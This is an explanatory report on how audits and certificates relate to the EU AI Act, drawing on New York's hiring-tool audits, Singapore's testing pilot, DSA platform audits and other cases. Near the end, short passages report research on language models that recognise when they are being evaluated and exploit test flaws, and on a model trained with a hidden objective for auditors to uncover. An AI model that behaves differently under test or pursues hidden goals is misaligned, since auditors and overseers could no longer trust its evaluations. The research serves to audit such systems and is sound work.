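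A compulsory audit also covers careless providers. But legislators have to write the criteria into law or let someone else choose them, and an industry that cannot avoid an audit has a strong incentive to lobby for an easy one. Once a weak requirement is in force, companies can cite it as proof that they have done enough. Illinois avoided a dispute over safety thresholds by having companies audited against their own frameworks, which also made the audits easier to pass.

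Governments can use voluntary schemes to find out which tests work before making any of them compulsory. Malta's rules already let another authority require a recognition that is otherwise optional. Singapore's sandbox could supply test methods, and its accreditation programme could supply the people to apply them. For hiring tools, the tests most ready to be made compulsory are probably selection-rate comparisons and paired-CV tests, because they are cheap, need no access to the model and produce a number that legislators can set a limit on.

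## Does a national audit or certificate count under EU law?

A national audit or certificate can supply evidence for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, but it creates no presumption of conformity and does not replace the assessment procedure in Article 43. If the ranking tool's provider passes a voluntary French or Maltese audit in 2027 but first sells the tool in 2028, it must still carry out internal control, sign the EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark before the sale.

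### Why a certificate creates no presumption

National certificates are not among the cases in which the Act presumes that a system complies. Under Article 40(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, the presumption applies to systems that conform to harmonised standards whose references are published in the Official Journal, and only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before submitting its reference for publication. The Act provides no such review for the criteria of a national scheme.

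An auditor can still audit against a harmonised standard. If a French certifier checked the provider's quality management system against EN 18286 and found no faults, the certificate would be good evidence that the provider follows that standard. The presumption of conformity would come from following the standard, so the provider would have it even without the certificate. If the provider stopped following the standard, it would lose the presumption, even if the certificate had two years left.

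Article 42 adds three narrower presumptions. Two concern cybersecurity, and the third, on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, concerns data. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting in which people will use it, the system is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which covers how well the data fit that setting. If the ranking tool is for shop jobs in Germany, an audit report that traces the training CVs to German retailers helps to prove the fact on which the presumption depends. This is probably the closest a national audit comes to having a legal effect, but the presumption covers only one paragraph of Article 10, and the CVs could still be full of biased hiring decisions.

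Article 43(2) requires internal control for the ranking tool and does not let the provider submit a national certificate instead (European Commission, *Article 43*). Where legislators wanted companies to reuse paperwork, they said so in the law. Under the 2026 amendments, a deployer that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights may refer to its existing data protection impact assessment. A certifier may support its application for designation with documents from earlier designations. The amendments contain no similar rule for national AI certificates.

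National test methods may gain a larger role. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform standardisation would allow wider use of external technical specifications under defined conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Other standards developers could also contribute to the European system. If the proposal becomes law, a good test method from a national scheme might be included in EU standards, but the scheme's certificates would remain ordinary evidence.

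### What a voluntary national label may claim

According to the European Commission's *Article 48* page, the AI Act's CE mark is governed by Article 30 of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, the EU's general law on accreditation and CE marking. Under Article 30, the CE mark is the only mark that attests a product's conformity with the EU laws that require the mark. A national seal therefore cannot attest conformity with the AI Act, even if its audit was stricter than internal control.

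Other marks may appear on a product as long as the CE mark stays visible and legible and keeps its meaning. Article 30 bans marks that are likely to mislead people about what the CE mark means. For example, a member state's voluntary label for hiring tools could truthfully state that an independent auditor compared the tool's results for men and women in May 2027, but not that the tool was "approved under the AI Act".

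A shop manager who sees a label reading "State-certified trustworthy AI" next to the CE mark may think that the state has checked whether the tool complies with the Act. The scheme's owner can reduce this risk by printing the criteria, version and date on the label, with a statement that the label does not attest conformity with EU law. Member states must act against improper use of the CE mark, and their penalties may include criminal sanctions for serious cases.

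Advertising can also help a buyer tell the two kinds of check apart. Under Article 48(4), if a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its identification number must appear in any promotional material that says the system meets the requirements for the CE mark. A brochure for the ranking tool that mentions the CE mark will not include such a number, even if it shows national seals.

The Commission plans to review the general framework for product law, including the rules on the CE mark, as part of a "European product act", according to a June 2026 briefing (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

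### What a member state may not add

Under Recital 129, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129* page, member states should not create "unjustified obstacles" to high-risk systems that comply with the Act and bear the CE mark. A national law banning the sale of hiring tools that lack a national label would very probably be such an obstacle. If every member state passed such a law, a provider would need 27 labels to sell one tool throughout the EU, which would defeat the Act's aim of creating a common market.

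"Unjustified" is open to interpretation, and a recital is not binding by itself. Employment is also a special case because Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A member state might use this provision to require that the retail chain have any AI tool audited before using it on its staff. It is less clear whether job applicants count as workers under Article 2(11). A rule that in practice kept compliant tools off the market would also risk a legal challenge.

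Buyers have more freedom than legislators to require a particular label. The retail chain can refuse to buy any tool without it. A public hospital can ask for a label in a tender, but EU procurement law requires it to accept other labels with equivalent requirements.

### National cybersecurity schemes

Under Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Act, a national cybersecurity scheme also ceases to have effect for products, services and processes that a European scheme covers, from a date set in the act that establishes the European scheme. After that date, member states may not introduce new national schemes for them, but existing national certificates stay valid until they expire. EUCC, the European scheme for hardware and software, has replaced national schemes based on the Common Criteria in this way.

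No European scheme yet covers the weaknesses of AI models, so a member state could set up its own scheme for testing resistance to data poisoning. Suppose the ranking tool's provider obtained a national certificate valid until the end of 2030, and a European AI scheme replaced the national scheme in 2029. The provider could keep using the certificate until it expired but could not renew it.

That certificate would never create a presumption that the tool is secure, because Article 42(2) reserves this effect for European schemes. The provider could still use the test results as evidence that the tool meets Article 15, and those results might be more informative about poisoning than a European certificate for the tool's login system.

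Whether a European scheme replaces a national one also depends on what the European scheme covers. Germany's AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services contains criteria on bias and explainability as well as security. A European cybersecurity scheme might replace the security criteria, but it would probably not cover the rest.

### Audits from outside the EU

The ranking tool's provider can hire an auditor from any country and include a British or Singaporean test report in its technical documentation. The auditor's country matters when the Act requires a notified body, as it may for the software that identifies banned fans in a stadium.

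The European Commission's *Article 39* page lists two conditions for a foreign assessor to do a notified body's work. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the assessor's country, and the assessor must meet the Article 31 requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A British certifier therefore cannot qualify while the EU has no such agreement with the UK, even if it meets the requirements.

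None of the EU's agreements with the United Kingdom, Australia or Singapore appears to cover the AI Act:

- **United Kingdom:** the trade agreement that followed Brexit has no general mutual recognition of conformity assessments, and British certifiers lost their status as notified bodies.
- **Australia:** a mutual recognition agreement has been in force since 1999, but it covers listed product sectors, such as medical devices, and is much older than the AI Act.
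- **Singapore:** the trade agreement in force since 2019 has rules on testing electronics, but it does not let Singaporean firms act as notified bodies for AI.

A certifier from outside the EU can set up a company in a member state and apply there for designation as a notified body. The British company BSI already runs a notified body for medical devices in the Netherlands. That body answers to the Dutch authorities, as the EU wants.

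### Should the EU recognise foreign assessments?

Under Recital 127 of the Act, the Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements (European Commission, *Recital 127*). The recital links this to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

Agreements would also save the cost of a second assessment of the same system, which adds little if the first assessor was competent. They would add foreign assessors to the pool, which could ease a shortage when the rules for AI in products start to apply. Because agreements usually work in both directions, European certifiers could gain customers abroad too.

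One objection concerns supervision. German authorities can restrict or withdraw the designation of a careless notified body in Germany, but the EU would depend on Singaporean authorities to notice and act if an assessor in Singapore were careless. Providers could also look for the country with the most lenient assessors, and European applicants or patients would bear the consequences.

Another objection is that countries disagree about what AI systems should achieve. Singapore's sandbox has no common pass mark, and auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer keeps its own promises. If the EU accepted such results as proof of compliance, it would give up control over the level of protection.

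This second objection is strong against recognising another country's rules, but under Recital 127's more modest proposal, foreign assessors would apply the AI Act's own requirements, so the level of protection would stay the same on paper. The main difficulty would be supervision, which an agreement could address through joint inspections and a right for the EU to suspend an assessor. It would be sensible to finish the European standards first, because until then even two assessors in the same EU city may disagree about what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

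The EU could start by making foreign test data easier to reuse while leaving the verdict to a European assessor, who would have to check whether the test fits European conditions. For example, even if a Singaporean laboratory ran a flawless paired test with Chinese, Malay and Indian names, the results would show little about how the ranking tool treats applicants with Turkish names in Germany.

### A self-certification with the Fraunhofer catalogue

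Researchers in Graz, Austria, tested how far a national assessment method can help a provider comply with EU law. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess software that recognises emotions in faces, and reported on the assessment in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026).

The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first judges how much harm the system could do in each dimension. Where the potential harm is significant, the assessor collects documents, technical data and operating data, then uses them to argue that the system meets each criterion. Fraunhofer wrote the catalogue with the AI Act in mind but finished it before legislators agreed on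 the final text.

The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. It sorts faces into four classes: anger, fear, calm and surprise. In earlier work, the team had applied the catalogue to the original software and found gaps, but nobody was developing that software any longer. This time the team worked in four steps:

1. They rebuilt the original model so that they could change it.
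2. They assessed the rebuilt model for reliability and fairness.
3. They improved the model and its data to close the gaps.
4. They answered the catalogue's questions on the two dimensions again for the improved model.

#### What the tests found

The rebuilt model classified about 54% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four equally common classes. Technical tests then showed that the model gave its chosen answer an average probability of only about 27%. It therefore hardly preferred that answer to the other three, which the accuracy figures had not shown. The training data also had no labels for sex, ethnic group or age, which made a fairness test impossible.

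The team added a third collection of photos, enlarged the model from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000, and trained it on images altered to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They used other software to estimate each person's sex, ethnic group and age.

| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
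| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and Black people | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not measured | 54.9% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. It exceeded their minimum accuracy of 60%, and they considered the gaps between groups acceptable.

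An outside auditor might have judged these results more strictly. The study sets no maximum gap between groups, and the model's accuracy was almost eight percentage points lower for Black people than for white people, which makes its error rate roughly a quarter higher. Accuracy for the oldest group was more than 20 points below that of the younger groups. The researchers did not close this gap because they found no more training photos of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They added that a provider would have to close it before certifying the system for other uses.

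The rise in confidence may not be an improvement either. If 78.7% is the average over all test images, the improved model is right about ten percentage points less often than its confidence suggests. Buscemi and colleagues' mapping of the AI Act includes a check for this, called "model calibration". In a hiring tool, such overconfidence could lead recruiters to trust a wrong score.

The figures are also weaker evidence of the improvement than they appear, because the team tested the two models on different data. The fairness results depend on software that guessed people's ethnic group and age from photos. The same people built, improved and assessed the model. They had time to assess only two dimensions, although others carried a similar level of risk.

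The study is more convincing about the value of testing during development. The catalogue relies mainly on documentation, and a reader of the original accuracy tables would have missed the low confidence. To answer the questions on fairness, the team had to obtain data they had done without, and they produced much of the documentation by answering questions as they worked.

#### The gap between passing and complying

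Autischer and colleagues explained that their result did not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the harmonised standards were unfinished and the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after release. It would first have to check whether the intended use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

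This system recognises emotions, which counts as a biometric use under Annex III, point 1, and the standards that would allow its provider to use internal control are still missing. If the high-risk rules applied today, the provider would therefore need a notified body even if it answered every question in the catalogue perfectly.

The ranking tool's provider is in a better position, since the Act requires it to assess its own product. It could use the Fraunhofer catalogue to organise the assessment, as long as it also checked every requirement in Articles 8 to 15 that the catalogue leaves out.

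### What the ranking tool's provider can reuse

Before reusing a national audit file, the provider should check that the auditor examined the version now on sale. An audit of version 3 in spring 2027 is weak evidence about version 5 if version 5 uses a different language model. The provider also needs proof that it set the pass thresholds before the tests, as Article 9(8) requires. Because a certificate proves little without the test results, the contract with the auditor should let the provider show authorities the full report.

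A smaller company that wants to supply simplified technical documentation must use the Commission's form, so it has to transfer the relevant audit findings to that form rather than just attach the audit report.

The table assumes a thorough national audit that covered both the provider's procedures and the tool itself.

| Part of the national audit file | AI Act document | Can the provider reuse it? |
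|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool, its purpose and its design | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Yes, after updating it to the current version |
| Accuracy and bias tests | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Yes, if the version, test data and thresholds still fit |
| Origin and quality of the training CVs | Data section of the technical documentation | Yes, with new checks on any data added since |
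| Tests for data poisoning and other attacks | Cybersecurity section of the technical documentation | Partly; the provider must add any relevant attack in Article 15 that the auditor did not test |
| Risk assessment | Risk management records (Article 9) | Partly; it must cover harm to applicants, not just to the company |
| Evidence from an ISO/IEC 42001 or French process audit | Quality management system documents (Article 17) | Partly; the provider must fill the gaps, for example by using EN 18286 |
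| Plan for checking the tool after release | Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Partly; the provider must adapt it to the Act |
| The auditor's overall verdict | Record of internal control (Annex VI) | No; the provider must carry out the three checks itself and reach its own conclusion |
| The certificate | EU declaration of conformity | No; the provider must write and sign a new declaration |
| The national label | CE mark | No; the provider must affix the CE mark separately |
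| An entry in a national list of certified products | Entry in the EU database | No; the provider must register itself and the tool |

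## Do audits and certificates make AI systems safer or fairer?

There is little evidence either way so far. Most studies of compulsory AI audits measure compliance, such as whether companies obtained an audit, published it or passed it. To show that audits reduce harm, researchers would need to measure effects on people, such as how much more often a hiring tool rejects one group than another. They would also need a comparison, such as the same tools before and after audits began. Apparently nobody has published such a comparison for AI.

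### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can complete its audit, although other discrimination law still applies.

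Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search as job seekers would for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion or uses to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool fits that description. An employer without a report may use no tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be withholding a bad result.

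*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 audits that could be found up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, the American four-fifths threshold. The figures were often poor evidence about the tools. Some reports (16%) used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data on its own applicants.

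Missing data caused the most trouble, as 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants of unknown group all belonged to it, the group's true selection rate *r* would lie within these limits:

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le r\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

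Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 54 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.72 with none of them shortlisted and 1.39 with all of them shortlisted. Under such extreme assumptions about the unknown applicants, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones.

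The city has also done little to check the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public bodies, reported on the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

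Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. They report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

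All three investigations measure compliance. They do not show whether hiring became fairer.

### A study of real hiring outcomes

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring harm. It used data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the American company pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of current employees. The model recommended 58% of applicants for the average position, and employers typically rejected the others.

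Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
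|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% | 29,320 |

Earlier research by pymetrics used pooled figures and found no difference large enough to prompt an investigation. In another study, which pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Their finding about the company's method can be correct even though many positions had unequal results.

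These results do not prove that the rejected applicants were suitable, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The data also end before New York's audits began, so they cannot show whether the law helped. But the results expose a weakness in the law's audit method, because the city's guidance lets auditors pool several employers' data. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled figures could show no difference between men and women.

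The study also found a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would explain. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring this risk below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent of each other.

### Singapore's pilot

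Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, tested AI applications rather than reviewing paperwork. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes 17 applications, including a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, Changi Airport's chatbot and an assistant for anti-money-laundering staff. Inaccurate output was the most common concern, and five companies gave unfair bias high priority.

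Testers reported these difficulties:

| Difficulty | Applications affected (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating suitable test data | 13 |
| Technical access to the application, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security limits | 5 |
| No view of the steps inside the application | 4 |
| Access to human experts | 4 |
| Getting the same result twice | 3 |

One of the tested products, sold by the Taiwanese company Mind Interview, resembles the ranking tool. It scores applicants' answers to three interview questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) explains that the testing firm Fairly AI invented applicants of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers and required a ratio of at least 0.8. The firm also wrote good and bad answers and checked that the good ones scored above the average and the bad ones below it. Scores varied between runs, so the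 testers had to work out how many repetitions they needed. The second test is easy to pass, because a tool that gave an excellent answer 51 points when the average was 50 would meet the criterion for good answers.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. With 300 cases, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 100, but only a 26% chance if it affects one in 1,000. Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, writes in the report that about 10,000 prompts will catch a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 with 99.99% confidence. This is wrong, because 10,000 independent prompts give only a 63% chance of catching it, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

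The testers checked the products for potential harm, but the organisers chose not to see the results. The pilot therefore shows that outsiders can test such products in a few weeks, but not how many products failed or whether the companies fixed them.

### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with the law, including its rules on the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertising. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors handled three of these rules on algorithms, and note that little is known about how effective the audits are.

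KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits itself, found that positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second years, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The platforms may have improved, or the auditors may have become more lenient or declined to judge the most difficult questions.

The last explanation has some support. Auditors disagreed with platforms quite often on individual duties, and the professional magazine Compact (2026) reports that every first-year report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. But auditors were much less critical on the central duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found negative opinions on this duty for only one company, X. Auditors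 mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process. For four platforms under investigation by the European Commission, they gave no opinion on this duty.

An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this restraint because the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later reached a different conclusion. The public therefore gets no independent opinion in cases where there is already reason for concern. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors for gaps in their reports and reluctance to interpret the law.

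### The PIP breast implants

Product certification has a much longer history. In one of its worst failures, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

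According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in the *Schmitt* case, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all by appointment. It never inspected the business records or had an implant tested. The patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical device rules to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

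EU law is now stricter. Under the 2017 medical device regulation, notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year. They must also visit unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples or check the production process. These rules make the same fraud harder, but their existence is not evidence that patients are safer.

The periodic audits under Annex VII of the AI Act need not include surprise visits. A provider could replace the language model inside a certified system with a cheaper one. To detect this, an auditor could, without warning the provider, obtain the version a customer is using and compare its hash with that of the certified version.

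### When the audited company pays

X rejected the recommendations on systemic risk from its critical auditor, FTI, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for the second year, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, so the switch does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor. But it could give auditors who want to keep their clients a reason to be less critical.

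One remedy is for a public body to choose the auditor and pay from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

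For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Unlike the New York studies, this experiment measured harm and compared two kinds of audit. Because it changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than deciding whether a hiring tool is fair.

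The AI Act comes closest to the Gujarat model for systems under the AI Office. The Commission arranges the assessment of these systems, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

### When auditors cannot see enough

Wright and colleagues point out that New York's law places its duties on employers, who usually rent their tools from vendors. Neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or its software's inner workings.

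More access can help testers find the cause of an error, as it did in Singapore's pilot. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve compared the AI's summaries with an expert's. It also checked the facts the AI had extracted from each report and the advice those facts implied under medical guidelines, so it could tell whether an error came from misreading the report or from applying the guidelines wrongly.

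Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the benefit of this access precisely, but the result supports letting auditors examine more than a system's outputs.

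The most direct remedy would be a legal right of access, which the AI Act gives to notified bodies. An outside auditor of the ranking tool would have to rely on a contract. That contract could follow the terms of the pymetrics study, in which the company supplied the data but could not edit, restrict or veto the research. This independence mattered as much as the data, because pymetrics had the same records and had published only pooled results.

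### When auditors disagree

The city reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17. Auditors also calculated even a simple ratio differently. New York compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include.

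Participants in the Singapore pilot wanted common standards on what to test and how, along with accreditation for testers. Standards would help auditors avoid errors such as using the wrong comparison group, but would help less where auditors have to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

Apparently no AI certification scheme has published a test of whether its auditors agree. In a fairly simple test, the scheme's operator could give five auditors the same version of a ranking tool, the same records and the same criteria, and compare their verdicts before they confer. If two passed the tool and three failed it, the operator would learn that the criteria were too vague before any buyer relied on a certificate.

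### When the system changes after the audit

An annual audit can be out of date within weeks. Of the 25 New York audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether the ratios changed because the tool had changed.

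Continuous assurance replaces the yearly report with checks that run all the time. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose a version for agentic systems, which can start new agents and combine tools faster than any human auditor can follow. They borrow the idea from cybersecurity, where companies monitor their defences constantly instead of relying on occasional inspections. Applied to the ranking tool, their method would work roughly like this:

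1. The provider turns a legal duty into a claim, such as "the tool does not disadvantage women".
2. It links the claim to a risk and to a control, for example a paired-CV test of every new version.
3. Software collects the test results and marks the control as passed or failed.
4. The software combines these results into a status for the claim, then for the whole tool, the company and finally a group of companies.
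5. A failure goes back to the managers responsible, and auditors can trace it from the law down to the test.

The researchers have done a limited trial of the framework, mapping Australian AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They also compared it with 13 other frameworks on a benchmark they had designed, and their framework reached the level they call "posture-ready". Neither exercise shows that continuous checks catch more faults than a yearly audit or prevent harm.

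Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. If a fair tool has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test by bad luck, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once a year. Staff who get used to false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Monitoring software also checks only what someone decided to measure, so a tool could pass every check for years while ranking older women too low.

### Models that recognise a test

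All these remedies rely on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, warns that this assumption is becoming less safe. According to the news summary *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the experts found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit flaws in the tests.

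Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at telling them apart.

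A hiring tool built on a language model may recognise an audit that uses invented CVs with identical work histories, because they look artificial. This does not necessarily change how the tool behaves, but auditors should take seriously the possibility that it does. As a precaution, they can change only the names on copies of real applications, mix them with ordinary ones and send them through the system recruiters use. They can then compare the results with those of an obvious test. A large difference would mean that the obvious test is poor evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

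### Costs and capacity

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's price. The Commission made these forecasts before the standards were written. For a company without a quality management system, a supporting study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

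The Commission's estimate for verification looks plausible for a modest test. Many of the Singapore tests took the company and the tester a combined 50 to 100 hours, which would cost €5,000 to €10,000 at an assumed rate of €100 an hour. Repeating such a test for every new version would soon cost more than that estimate.

A shortage of assessors can limit audits, as can a lack of money. It is still unclear how many notified bodies there will be for AI, but those for medical devices could not keep up with the work created by the stricter law that followed the PIP scandal. In January 2023, when the Commission proposed postponing the deadlines for those devices, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move many older devices to the new rules.
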